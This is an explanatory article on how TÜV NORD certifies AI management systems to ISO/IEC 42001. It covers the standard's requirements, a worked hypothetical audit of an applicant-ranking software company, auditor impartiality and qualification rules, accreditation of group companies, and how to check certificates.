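# TÜV NORD's certification of AI management systems to ISO/IEC 42001

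## What the standard asks for and what TÜV NORD sells

TÜV NORD is a German testing and certification group headquartered in Essen. Among other services, it audits how organizations manage artificial intelligence against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. An organization that passes receives a certificate valid for three years. The service is voluntary, according to TÜV NORD's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, and the client pays for it. TÜV NORD's *Auditing and Certification* gives no flat price because the fee depends on how much work the audit takes.

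The auditors examine the client's AI management system (AIMS), meaning the policies, roles, processes and records the client uses to govern the AI it develops, provides or uses. They do not certify AI products or a person's expertise.

### Two levels of checking

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Accreditation is formal recognition, usually by a national accreditation body, that the certification body itself works to international standards. In *Accreditation*, the British accreditation body UKAS describes its job as to "check the checkers", meaning certification bodies. ISO writes standards but does not certify or accredit anyone, so a company that advertises itself as "certified by ISO" is mistaken.

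A certification body can operate without accreditation, and UKAS and ISO both acknowledge that such a body may still be competent. UKAS adds that an unaccredited body will have trouble proving its competence, and that more and more buyers refuse its certificates. UKAS has an obvious interest in saying this, but ISO, which does not accredit anyone, also tells buyers to check for accreditation.

Several companies in the TÜV NORD group take part in the AI service, and a buyer should know which one they are contracting with. TÜV NORD CERT GmbH runs the service in Germany. TÜV UK Ltd, in Croydon, and TÜV NORD Nederland are the British and Dutch companies, and TÜV NORD (2026) reports accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 from both countries. TÜV NORD Indonesia sells certification and training in its own market. TÜV NORD's *Milestone for safe AI use within healthcare* credits one certificate for a Dutch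 client jointly to the German, British and Dutch companies.

### The requirements: clauses 4 to 10

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organizations of any size that provide or use products or services that include AI. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Europe adopted it in 2026 with no technical differences, according to BSI's *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2026). The price of the German edition, DIN's *Information technology* (2026), starts at €161.20.

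The first three clauses hold the scope, references and definitions. The requirements start at clause 4:

- Clause 4, context. The organization works out which laws, contracts and other circumstances bear on its AI, and what role it has toward each system (developer, provider, user and so on). It then sets the boundary of the AIMS in writing. That boundary can be narrow: AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from a group that UKAS co-founded, allows for a single department.
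- Clause 5, leadership. Top management adopts an AI policy and decides who ensures that the AIMS conforms to the standard and who reports on its performance.
- Clause 6, planning. The organization sets criteria for acceptable risk, designs its risk and impact assessments, chooses its controls and sets objectives for its AI, measurable ones where practicable.
- Clause 7, support. This covers money and staff, competence, awareness, communication and the control of documents.
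- Clause 8, operation. The organization does what it planned under clause 6. It repeats both assessments at planned intervals and whenever significant changes come up.
- Clause 9, performance evaluation. The organization measures how the AIMS is doing and audits it internally, and top management reviews the results.
- Clause 10, improvement. On finding a nonconformity, meaning a requirement it has not met, the organization corrects it, looks for the cause, checks whether the same fault exists elsewhere and later checks whether the fix worked.

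ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) share this structure. ISO uses the same clause titles and much of the same wording across its management system standards, so an organization can meet several of them with one management system.

### Risk assessment and impact assessment

Clause 6 calls for two assessments that newcomers can easily confuse. The AI risk assessment identifies what could help or hinder the organization in reaching its AI objectives, estimates the consequences and, where applicable, their likelihood, and ranks the results against the organization's own risk criteria. The AI system impact assessment examines how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and society.

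The two assessments overlap, because a risk assessment also has to consider consequences for individuals and societies, and the organization must feed the results of the impact assessment into it. But an assessment built only around business aims could easily miss harms that don't affect the organization. For example, a person whom an AI system wrongly turns down for a job, and who never learns why, will not complain, sue or cancel a contract.

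Clause 6 largely leaves the method for both to the client. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), deals with impact assessment alone.

### The 38 controls and the other annexes

In the standard, a control is a measure that maintains or changes a risk. Annex A lists 38 controls in nine areas.

| Area | Controls | Subject |
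|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | A written AI policy, its fit with other policies, its regular review |
| A.3 Internal organization | 2 | Roles and responsibilities; a way for people to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Records of the data, tools, computing resources and staff behind a system |
| A.5 Impacts | 4 | The impact assessment process, its records, effects on individuals and on society |
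| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Development objectives, specification, testing, deployment, monitoring, documentation, event logs |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Management, acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation of data |
| A.8 Information | 4 | User information, outside reports of harm, notice of incidents, reporting duties |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Processes and objectives for responsible use; keeping to the intended use |
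| A.10 Third parties | 3 | Division of responsibilities, suppliers, customers |

Most of these controls require the organization to define and document something. Hardly any require a specific result, and none sets a numerical threshold that an AI system must meet.

Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control. It is formally part of the requirements, but it uses "should" throughout, and a client does not have to justify which guidance it follows. Annexes C and D are for information only. Annex C lists eleven possible objectives, including fairness and privacy, and seven sources of risk. Annex D names sectors where an AIMS can apply, such as employment, and explains how to combine it with other management systems.

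### Leaving controls out

A client does not have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. It first decides how to treat each risk and which controls that requires, then compares its list with Annex A to check that it has not missed any necessary ones. It records the controls it applies and those it leaves out, with reasons, in the Statement of Applicability. A client can leave out a control, for all its AI systems or just one, because its risk assessment shows no need for it or because no outside requirement demands it. It can also add its own controls, and sometimes must, because Annex A is not meant to be complete.

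The Statement of Applicability is probably the most informative document in the file, because two companies can hold the same certificate and apply quite different sets of controls.

### An invented client

A hypothetical company of 60 people sells employers software for ranking job applicants. All the details and figures that follow are also invented. Recruiters upload applications for a vacancy, and the software sorts them from most to least suitable, using a model the company trained on its customers' past hiring decisions. The company already holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and some customers now want to see one for AI as well.

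An organization with an information security management system under ISO/IEC 27001 already controls its documents, audits itself and holds management reviews, and it can extend those routines to AI. TÜV NORD's *From an information security management system to an AI management system*, a free webinar announced for September 2026, listed risk management, supplier management and audits as areas of overlap, and gave training data and the model life cycle as examples of what is new. The AIQI Consortium expects more work for organizations that lack such a base, though it knows of no formal mapping between ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001.

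The company's first serious risk is that its model may have learned to rank older applicants low, because the past decisions in its data include few hires over the age of 50. In its risk assessment, the company records this as a threat to its stated objective of fair ranking, and therefore to some large contracts. In its impact assessment, it records that people could lose interviews because of their age. The company rates the risk as unacceptable and selects control A.7.4, on data quality, under which it must define and document requirements for its data and ensure that the data meet them.

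The company writes a rule that every training set must include at least 2,000 applicants over 50, with hiring outcomes that a second reviewer has checked for signs of age bias. An engineer tests each new set against the rule before training begins. The company can then show an auditor the approved rule, the test report for the set used to train the current model, and preferably a record of a set that failed and what the engineer did about it. Without test reports, the rule would satisfy only the first half of the control.

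The company chose the figure of 2,000 itself. Under the guidance in Annex B, organizations should consider bias and adjust data and model until performance and fairness are "acceptable for the use case", but they decide what is acceptable. A competitor could also pass with 500 if it could justify the number. Finding out whether either figure produces fair rankings requires testing the model itself. The company has to define those tests under another control, A.6.2.4, again with its own criteria.

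The second risk is that a busy recruiter may treat the ranking as a decision, read the top ten applications and reject everyone else unseen. The impact assessment has to cover this because the company can foresee it, even though it never intended it. For this risk, the company selects control A.8.2, which requires it to determine what information users need and provide it. Annex B suggests that this information include the system's purpose, its accuracy, the need for human oversight, and how and when to override the output.

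The company adds a notice above every ranked list, stating that the order is a suggestion and that accuracy drops for applicants with unusual careers. A short guide explains how to move an applicant up by hand. The company keeps as evidence the dated versions of both texts, a note on how it decided what to include, and the results of a trial in which recruiters had to find and explain the override. The trial addresses an easily overlooked point in Annex B, that the organization should validate that users can access the information and that it is complete, current and accurate.

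The notice goes to recruiters, though, and applicants never see it. Control A.8.3 matters more for applicants because it requires the company to give interested parties a way to report harm from the system.

The company lists all of these controls as applied in its Statement of Applicability. It could hardly leave out A.7.4, since it identified biased data as a danger in its risk assessment. It might leave out A.9.2 and A.9.3, which cover processes and objectives for responsible use, because it develops and sells the software but uses no AI system within the scope of its AIMS. That reason would no longer hold if its own personnel department started using the product to rank applicants.

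### Whom TÜV NORD addresses, and what else it sells

TÜV NORD CERT aims the service at companies that develop, operate or integrate AI, service providers that use AI for analysis or decisions, organizations with legal duties concerning AI, and companies that already run another management system. It presents the certificate as support for compliance with rules such as the EU AI Act, but acknowledges that it "does not automatically fulfill all legal requirements". The Indonesian company's page, TÜV NORD's *ISO 42001*, has a longer list of customers that includes banks, state-owned enterprises, hospitals, data centers and power utilities.

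The same Indonesian page offers training, self-assessments and gap analysis, which compares what a client has with what the standard requires, alongside the audit. Its courses cover an introduction to the standard, its implementation and internal auditing. In Germany, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), from the group's training arm, TÜV NORD Akademie, lists an intensive seminar on building an AI management system to ISO 42001. The group also certifies to ISO/IEC 27001 and its privacy extension, ISO/IEC 27701, both relevant to a company that stores job applications.

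Some of these extras could conflict with the audit, because a certification body must not check its own advice. The rules are in ISO/IEC 17021-1, for all certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, for those that certify AI management systems. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), from India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces both. A certification body may teach public courses limited to generic information. Before the audit, it may also check what the scope should be and whether the client is ready. It must not train a client in-house, recommend specific solutions, carry out the client's internal audits, or do preparatory work that shortens the certification audit.

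An open seminar is therefore harmless for the ranking company. A gap analysis is also fine if it only assesses whether the company is ready for the audit, but it becomes consultancy if the analyst recommends a particular test for age bias. Buying the advice from a sister company would not solve the problem, because NABCB's text treats consultancy from any related body as a significant threat to impartiality. The recognized remedy is to wait at least two years before certification.

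TÜV NORD's marketing is looser than these rules. Its general certification page offers support "in the implementation and further development of management systems". Support with implementation is close to consultancy, which a certifier may not provide. European Accreditation's *Question 41.1 Impartiality, Cl. 5.2.5 of ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* defines consultancy as taking part in establishing, implementing or maintaining a management system. The phrase may well be a copywriter's and describe nothing improper, but a client that wants both a gap analysis and a certificate from the group should ask beforehand, in writing, which company will do the analysis and whether its report will contain recommendations.

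## How the audit runs, from the offer to recertification

TÜV NORD divides the process into seven steps: inquiry and offer, preparation, stage 1 audit, stage 2 audit, certification decision, issue of the certificate, and surveillance followed by recertification after three years. It describes each step in about a line, and the detail is in the two standards that certification bodies must follow, the general ISO/IEC 17021-1 and the AI-specific ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025).

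TÜV NORD CERT also publishes service descriptions for dozens of standards in its *Downloads*, but as of December 2026 there was none for ISO/IEC 42001. The closest is its *Description of the Certification Procedure* (2022), which covers information security, business continuity and IT services. The same main deadlines appear in TÜV NORD's *Beschreibung des Zertifizierungsverfahrens* (2026), a German sheet for ISO 9001 and about a dozen other standards, so they probably apply to AI audits too. A client should still have them confirmed in the contract.

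### Offer and preparation

The client first tells TÜV NORD what it wants certified and describes its activities, sites, staff, legal obligations and any outsourced work that affects the AI management system. It must also say whether a consultant helped with the system and, if so, who it was. TÜV NORD can turn an application down, for instance because it has no auditors who know the client's kind of AI, but it must give its reasons.

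ISO/IEC 42006 limits how narrowly a client can draw the scope. The scope must include all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and the risk assessment must cover outside services the system depends on. The hypothetical maker of applicant-ranking software therefore probably could not certify its sales office and leave out the engineers who assemble the training data.

The contract, dates and audit plan come next. Before the audit, the certification body asks whether the client will withhold any confidential records, such as source code or raw data. If the certification body can't audit the system properly without them, the audit does not go ahead until the client arranges access. The ranking company agrees to show the auditors its thousands of job applications on a screen in its office, with the names hidden. It also learns the auditors' names early enough to object to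 one of them.

### Calculating the audit days

The length of the audit depends on how many people work on AI and on the client's role. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, from an audit firm, gives these figures and attributes them to ISO/IEC 42006:

| People in AI-related work | Days for an AI producer | Days for a developer, provider or user | Days for a client with several roles |
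|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 11–15 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 16–25 | 7 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 66–85 | 11 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

According to Sensiba, a producer is responsible for the full life cycle of a product or service that uses AI. The headcount includes contractors and staff in supporting functions such as IT, and each part-time worker counts as a fraction of a person.

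At the ranking company, 17 people work full time on the product and its model. Another 12, in IT, legal and customer support, spend a quarter of their time on it, equivalent to 3 full-time people. The total of 20 gives 7 auditor days. If the company's personnel department also used the software, the company would be a user as well as a producer, and the audit time would rise to 9.5 auditor days.

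Two auditors can split the 7 days between them, but the total stays the same. Travel does not count toward it, and time for checking corrections is extra. A lower headcount makes the audit cheaper, so clients have a reason to undercount. The certification body has to record how it determined the duration.

### Who may audit

Under ISO/IEC 42006, each auditor needs a university-level education, four years of practical work in IT or data protection, and at least one year of experience with AI. Each auditor must also have completed 24 hours of training that covers AIMS audits, and either ten audit days or three audits of management systems within the past five years.

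One year of experience with AI isn't much, but the standard partly compensates by requiring more of the team as a whole. Together, the auditors must understand machine learning methods, data quality, bias and impact assessment. They must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the AIMS. A technical expert can advise them but can't act as an auditor.

The team leader normally needs audit experience under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. During a transition period that runs into 2027, ISO accepts three ISO/IEC 27001 audits in place of the AI audits, presumably because few people had experience with AI audits in 2025. It is therefore worth asking how many AI audits the proposed leader has done.

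### Stage 1: is the client ready?

In stage 1 the auditor studies how the client has designed its AIMS, including the AI policy, risk assessment and chosen controls, and talks to staff. TÜV NORD CERT also checks whether the client has planned and carried out its internal audits and management review. The web page of TÜV NORD's Indonesian company lists the internal audits and management review as two separate steps before stage 1.

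A client therefore has to run its system for a while before the certifier arrives, and it can't buy the internal audit from the certifier. The ranking company sends its inquiry in January 2027. A freelance auditor does the internal audit in March, and the managing directors review the results in April.

Stage 1 follows on May 10 and 11. The auditor notices that the impact assessment predates a feature that drafts rejection letters. This could become a nonconformity in stage 2, so the auditor has to raise it now. TÜV NORD CERT expects clients to correct such weaknesses before stage 2. If it can't establish that the client is ready, it breaks off the audit. The company updates its assessment within two weeks.

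### Stage 2: does the system work in practice?

In stage 2, the auditors check whether the client does what its documents prescribe. They interview employees, watch them work and examine records. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires them to determine whether the AIMS is effective, whether the client has identified the controls it needs, and whether it has met the objectives it set for the system.

The auditors look at samples, and they must tell the client in the closing meeting and in the written report that this leaves some uncertainty. If a client has several sites that all do the same kind of work, the auditors may visit only some of them. TÜV NORD CERT also requires a central office to run one common management system for all the sites and audit each of them internally.

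Auditors grade a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and as minor if it doesn't. They must cite the requirement and the evidence, but may not suggest the cause or the solution. They may not record a nonconformity as an "opportunity for improvement".

### A major nonconformity

The ranking company's stage 2 audit takes place on June 14 and 15, 2027. An auditor asks for the test reports on four of the twelve training sets the company assembled over the past year. The set used to train the current model has no report. An engineer immediately counts the applicants over 50 in that set and finds 1,400, but the company's rule requires 2,000.

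The auditors grade this as major because the rule was the company's main protection against a risk it had rated unacceptable. They also record a minor nonconformity because the guide for recruiters still describes an old version of the override function.

TÜV NORD CERT gives clients six weeks from the last day of the audit to report their corrective actions for any nonconformities. Depending on how serious the nonconformity is, the client either shows that it has carried out the actions or gives dates by which it will. A client that misses the six-week deadline fails the audit.

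The company first repairs the immediate fault by returning to the previous model, whose training set had passed the test, and adding applicants over 50 to the deficient set. Then it looks for the cause and learns that only one engineer knew how to run the test, and that colleagues had gone ahead with training while that engineer was on vacation. It also searches the remaining files and finds a second set without a report. The company teaches two more people to run the test and changes its software so that training can't start until someone has filed a passing report.

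In September an auditor examines the log of recent training runs, sees that the software blocked one in August, and interviews the newly trained engineers. This evidence is enough to close the major nonconformity. For a minor nonconformity, the certification body only has to accept the client's plan before it grants the certificate, so the auditor can check the new recruiter guide a year later.

### Decision and certificate

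The auditors can only recommend certification. Someone who took no part in the audit reviews the file and decides, which TÜV NORD calls a four-eyes decision. ISO/IEC 42006 requires whoever reviews the audit report to meet the same education and experience criteria as the auditors. The person who makes the final decision may know less about AI if a different employee reviewed the report.

The certificate must name the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on. It must also state that it does not authorize the client to label products, processes or services. The ranking company can announce on its website that it has a certified management system, but it can't put the certification mark on its software.

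### Three years of surveillance

Surveillance audits are smaller than the initial audit. Each one covers the latest internal audits and management review, action on earlier nonconformities, complaints, changes to the system and the client's use of the certification mark. The certification body can keep the certificate in force based on the lead auditor's positive conclusion, without a new independent decision, unless a major nonconformity or something similarly serious comes up.

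Between audits, the client must report major changes without delay, such as a new owner or the departure of key technical staff. TÜV NORD can visit at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint or serious incident. If the client refuses a surveillance audit, the certification body must suspend the certificate, which is then temporarily invalid. A suspension usually lasts six months at most, and a client that hasn't resolved the problem by the deadline loses the certificate or part of its scope.

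The recertification audit covers every requirement again. The company's full cycle looks like this:

| Date | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| June 15, 2027 | Stage 2 ends | |
| July 23, 2027 | Company reports its corrective actions | July 27, 2027, or it fails the audit |
| September 6, 2027 | Auditor verifies the correction of the major nonconformity | December 15, 2027, or TÜV NORD repeats stage 2 |
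| September 20, 2027 | Certification decision | |
| June 2028 | First surveillance audit | September 20, 2028 |
| June 2029 | Second surveillance audit | End of 2029 |
| May 2030 | Recertification audit | September 19, 2030, when the certificate expires |
| July 2030 | Recertification decision | September 19, 2030 |

The last deadline, for the renewal decision, is uncertain. The 2022 sheet for ISO/IEC 27001 allows up to six months after the certificate expires to check corrections and decide on renewal. TÜV NORD's 2026 sheet for other standards requires the decision before the expiry date. Planning for the earlier deadline is safer, because under ISO/IEC 17021-1 a late renewal does not extend the old certificate, so the client could be without a valid one for a time.

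### Combining the audit with ISO/IEC 27001

The ranking company already has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and TÜV NORD's *ISO 27001 certification* outlines almost the same sequence of steps. TÜV NORD CERT's *ISO/IEC 27001 certification* lists integrated certification audits as a benefit of the structure that such standards share. ISO/IEC 42006 permits these audits only if the auditor can tell which documents belong to the AIMS and the combined audit still meets all the requirements for certifying the AIMS. The AI findings must also be easy to identify in the report.

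The company can't reuse its information security evidence for questions specific to AI. An assessment of how someone might steal job applications won't show whether the ranking disadvantages people over 50. The company still needs an AI risk assessment, an impact assessment and a Statement of Applicability for the AI controls, supported by at least some new records. Even an experienced ISO/IEC 27001 auditor needs the additional AI qualifications.

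Certification bodies also calculate audit time differently for ISO/IEC 27001. They generally count everyone who works under the organization's control, as European Accreditation's *Question 48.5 Audit time determination* explains. For the ranking company, that means all 60 people, compared with 20 for the AI audit. Certification bodies also consider whether audits are combined when they set the time, so the company should ask for one offer for combined audits and another for separate audits.

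### What the audit leaves untested

The auditors don't measure how accurate or biased a model is. They may see source code and data, and nothing prevents them from watching a test, but the rules don't require them to run the model themselves. If the client has made fair ranking one of its objectives, the auditors check whether it met that objective by the client's own measure. Even if every training set passed the ranking company's rule, the model could still rank older applicants too low.

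Sampling can also miss faults in the process itself. Two of the company's twelve training sets had no test report. If the auditor had drawn four sets at random, the chance of missing both would have been 42 percent (10/12 × 9/11 × 8/10 × 7/9). A careful auditor would always ask for the set used to train the current model, which makes this fault more likely to be found but doesn't help with faults that nobody has thought of.

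Models also change more often than audits take place. This company trains a new one every month, so it may put about twelve into service between surveillance audits. A customer who wants to know how the current model treats older applicants has to ask for test results on that model or commission a test.

The auditors must know the laws that apply to AI, and they judge whether the management system enables the client to meet its legal obligations. They do not certify that the client has met them, and a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that the audit is not a legal compliance check.

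### The client pays the auditor

TÜV NORD is paid by the companies it audits. It could lose a customer if its auditor is strict, because certified companies can move to another certification body. TÜV NORD CERT also takes over clients from competitors this way. Other companies in the group sell courses and gap analyses to the same market.

Besides limiting training and gap analysis, the impartiality rules in ISO/IEC 42006 forbid a certifier to advise its AIMS clients on information security, data protection or risk management. It can't, for example, serve as a client's external data protection officer. Employees who have advised a client should not take part in its audits for at least two years. The certifier also may not suggest that certification will be easier or cheaper with a particular consultant.

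The rules on money are more general. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certification body to examine its sources of income and show that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality. The body must also consult interested parties, with no single interest dominating. TÜV NORD CERT publishes an impartiality policy and a document on appeals and complaints. It also says that its auditors generally have permanent positions and that this ensures their independence.

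That last argument is only partly convincing. A permanent employee is less likely to have a consulting business on the side, but still depends on an employer funded by clients' fees, as does the colleague who makes the certification decision. Customers and the public can't easily spot a lenient audit, because the certifier must keep the details confidential unless the client agrees to release them. The main outside check is the accreditation body, whose assessors can examine the certifier's work and sit in on its audits.

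## How to check a certificate: accreditation and the first client

The TÜV NORD group has a British accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from UKAS and a Dutch one from the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA). Representatives of both bodies presented them to the group's chief executive, Dirk Stenkamp, in Essen on January 30, 2026. TÜV NORD's announcement does not specify which company in the group holds which accreditation.

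An accreditation belongs to one company, not to every company with the same brand. For example, TÜV NORD's competitor DEKRA (2025) announced an accreditation for its American company, DEKRA Certification, Inc., but on a separate page it describes its Dutch company, DEKRA Certification B.V., as still applying to the RvA.

### Which TÜV NORD company holds what

Readers can confirm the British accreditation in UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for TÜV UK Ltd, number 0065, which lists ISO/IEC 42001 as of June 8, 2026. The accreditation covers clients that develop, produce, provide or use AI, so TÜV UK could certify the hypothetical maker of applicant-ranking software. TÜV UK may also issue accredited certificates abroad, although its Croydon office is the only location on the schedule.

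The schedule gives no start date, but other announcements narrow it down. In September 2025 UKAS counted TÜV UK among seven certification bodies that were close to accreditation. BSI, the British standards and certification company, was the first of the seven to be accredited, which it announced on November 17. TÜV UK must therefore have been accredited between mid-November 2025 and the ceremony in January.

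The Dutch accreditation is harder to confirm. The RvA's chairman, Roeland Nieuweboer, attended the ceremony and welcomed the accreditation, so there is little reason to doubt that it exists. The holder is probably TÜV NORD Nederland, in Son en Breugel, but the accreditation's start date and exact scope are unconfirmed. The RvA's register, *All accredited bodies*, lists the company under number C253, which covers only product certification. A decision on workplace safety by the Dutch labor minister gives the company's number for management systems as C029 (Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, 2024). A buyer offered a Dutch certificate should look up C029 and check that ISO/IEC 42001 is in its scope.

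There is no sign of a German accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. DAkkS's *Akkreditierung* (2025), the annex for TÜV NORD CERT's IT-related work, covers information security, IT service management, business continuity, and industrial and vehicle cybersecurity, but not AI management systems. The annex dates from January 28, 2025, so they may have been added since, and DAkkS refers readers to its online database for the current status. But a year later TÜV NORD still did not claim a German accreditation for this standard, and mentioned DAkkS only as an accreditation body it works with.

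This is awkward for German clients because the German service page, TÜV NORD's *ISO/IEC 42001*, lists TÜV NORD CERT as the contact. That company may well sell the audit and supply the auditors while TÜV UK or the Dutch company issues the certificate. This would be legitimate, but the offer should name the issuing company and its accreditation body. If TÜV NORD CERT plans to issue the certificate itself, the client should ask which accreditation covers it.

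### Is a foreign accreditation worth less?

Accreditation bodies have agreements to accept each other's accreditations as equivalent, so in principle it doesn't matter which of them accredited the certifier. Staatscourant (2022), the Dutch government gazette, names three networks that maintain such agreements: EA in Europe, IAF for certification worldwide, and ILAC for testing, calibration and inspection.

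EU law goes further than the agreements. Regulation 765/2008 requires national authorities to recognize accreditation certificates from other member states as equivalent, as DAkkS notes on the back of its own certificates. A German authority therefore can't reject an RvA accreditation just because it is Dutch. This rule has not covered UKAS since the United Kingdom left the EU, so recognition of UKAS accreditations depends on the agreements.

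Private customers can set stricter requirements. If a carmaker's purchasing terms require DAkkS accreditation, a supplier with a UKAS-accredited certificate can make a good case that the two are equivalent, but the carmaker doesn't have to award it the contract. The supplier should agree with the customer on which accreditation is acceptable before ordering the audit.

These agreements make TÜV UK's accreditation acceptable in Germany, but they don't let another company, such as TÜV NORD CERT, issue accredited certificates under it.

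### TÜV NORD and its competitors

TÜV NORD was early compared with Britain but rather late compared with the Netherlands. In August 2024, the Dutch accreditation body, RvA, announced a pilot with three certification bodies (*Pilot for accreditation of certification of AI management systems under ISO 42001*, 2024). BSI (2024) announced its RvA accreditation on December 9, 2024, more than a year before the ceremony in Essen. The RvA has also accredited DNV, a Norwegian certifier.

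In the United Kingdom, BSI (2025) was again the first to be accredited. TÜV UK followed within about ten weeks, while 12 more certification bodies were still applying in a second group. Two other German certifiers were accredited by the American accreditation body, ANAB. DEKRA announced its accreditation on November 4, 2025, and DQS (2026) followed on February 26, 2026.

Being accredited a few months earlier is little evidence of a better audit, but the accreditation dates help in judging older certificates. LRQA's *Certificate of Approval* (2025) for ANS, a cloud services company in Manchester, dates from September 19, 2025, two months before UKAS accredited anyone for this standard, so LRQA can't have issued it under UKAS accreditation. LRQA was in the same pilot as TÜV UK and has since obtained its accreditation. Any ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that TÜV UK issued before mid-November 2025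 would also have lacked UKAS accreditation. A buyer who is shown such a certificate should ask whether the certifier has since reissued it under accreditation.

### Mentech, the first client

Mentech Innovation, an Eindhoven company, makes AI products for long-term care. Its product HUME detects tension and stress in people receiving care, and its virtual assistant NOA is intended to reduce the workload of care staff. TÜV NORD calls Mentech's certificate "this first certificate" in its announcement, presumably meaning the group's first for ISO/IEC 42001. TÜV NORD names no other client in this announcement or the one about the accreditations.

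The announcement credits three group companies jointly and doesn't identify the certificate's issuer. It gives no date, certificate number, scope or accreditation body, so a care home thinking of buying HUME can't tell from it whether the certificate covers HUME.

It is also unclear whether the certificate was accredited from the start. UKAS assessors watched certification bodies at work during the pilot, so a certifier could have clients before it was accredited. Mentech may have been one of those early clients or may have come later. A copy of the certificate would probably settle both questions.

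TÜV NORD also describes Mentech as "one of the first organisations in Europe" to receive the certificate. This is hard to check without a date, but Mentech was probably not the first even in its own country. In a headline, DNV called its certificate for Metyis, a consulting firm with roots in Amsterdam, the first in the Netherlands, but in the article it said only that Metyis was its first Dutch client to be certified. Metyis confirms that it has the certificate but not that it was first. "One of the first" could be true of all these companies, so a buyer has no reason to give it any weight.

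### Reading a certificate

Without Mentech's certificate, the best way to learn what to look for is to read others. TÜV NORD Nederland's *Certificate for the information security management system* (2025), for the engineering group Viro, shows how a company in the TÜV NORD group lays out a certificate, but it is for ISO/IEC 27001 and is not about AI. Two certificates from competitors are for ISO/IEC 42001: LL-C's *Certificate* (2026) for Auditdata, a company in Copenhagen, and LRQA's *Certificate of Approval* (2026), the newer version of ANS's certificate.

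| | Viro | Auditdata | ANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Issuer | TÜV NORD Nederland B.V. | LL-C | LRQA Limited |
| Scope, shortened | Engineering and project management | Use of AI in software development, consulting and internal processes | Use of Copilot and Copilot Studio, including in cloud services, consulting and training |
| Statement of Applicability | Version 1.0, December 16, 2024 | Version 02, March 12, 2026 | Version 8.0, undated |
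| Start of certificate or current issue | October 8, 2025 | April 9, 2026 | July 13, 2026 |
| Expiry | October 8, 2028 | April 8, 2029 | September 18, 2028 |
| Number | CERT-000670-TN | 450027 | 00050501 |

1. Find the issuing company. Its full legal name is usually near the signature or in the small print. On Viro's certificate it is TÜV NORD Nederland B.V., and that is the name to look up, since "TÜV NORD" alone could mean any company in the group.

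2. Look for the accreditation mark, which is the accreditation body's logo, usually with the certifier's accreditation number. The certifier's own logo doesn't count, however official it looks. None of the three certificates names an accreditation body in its wording, so a reader who has only a typed copy can't tell whether they are accredited.

3. Read the scope, including any appendix. Viro's appendix lists 14 further entries in the Netherlands, Germany and Belgium, all with the same field of application. ANS has two sites with different scopes. The one in Manchester covers hosting, design, consulting and training, among other things, while the one in Ahmedabad, India, covers only support for managed and professional services.

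4. Note the version of the Statement of Applicability and ask the company for that version. It may refuse, since the document can reveal a good deal about its defenses, but it might show a shortened copy or answer questions about particular controls. The customer of a company that ranks job applicants would want to know at least whether it applies the controls on data quality and on reports of harm.

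5. Check the dates. Auditdata's certificate has the most detail: the last day on site was April 2, 2026, the decision came a week later, and the first surveillance audit is due by April 9, 2027. After that date, a customer should ask whether the audit took place. An expiry date in 2029 doesn't rule out a suspension in 2027.

6. Make two checks outside the document. The first is in the accreditation body's register, to see whether the issuer's accreditation includes ISO/IEC 42001. For ANS, UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for LRQA, issued on November 13, lists AI management systems, though it gives the standard's year as 2025, apparently a slip for 2023. The second check is with the certifier, to see whether the certificate is genuine and still valid. LL-C prints a code for this that works on its website. For a TÜV NORD certificate, a buyer can send the registration number to the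 issuing company and ask.

Asking for the latest issue is also worthwhile. LRQA's two certificates for ANS have the same approval number and 2028 expiry date, but different scopes. Nothing on the 2025 copy shows that a newer one exists.

### How a narrow scope can mislead

All three certificates state their scope clearly. But a company can mislead customers if its website says only "ISO/IEC 42001 certified", because they may assume the certification covers the AI in the product they are buying.

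Auditdata's scope begins with the use of AI "to support software development, operation, and continual improvement of products." This more naturally means that Auditdata's staff use AI tools while working on the products, though it could be misread to mean that the certificate covers AI inside them. If a product contained an AI feature, the customer would have to ask whether the AIMS covers it, because the wording doesn't clearly include it.

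The ANS certificate is harder to interpret because its scope is so long. In 2025 it covered ANS as a user of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, along with support, consulting and training for customers in the use of AI. In 2026 LRQA added Copilot Studio, hosting, design, maintenance and all supporting business processes. Although the list now seems to cover most of a cloud company's business, the opening words still limit the AIMS to "ANS's role as an AI User" of these third-party tools. The scope excludes Microsoft's development of the underlying models and, on a plain reading, any AI system that ANS develops itself.

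That distinction is hard to make for Copilot Studio, which is a tool for building AI assistants. If ANS uses it to build an assistant for a customer, ANS is arguably a developer or provider of that assistant as well as a user of the tool. The customer should ask how the AIMS covers this work and which controls apply to it. They could also ask why the Statement of Applicability is still at version 8.0 after the scope grew so much. One possible explanation is that it already allowed for the new services.

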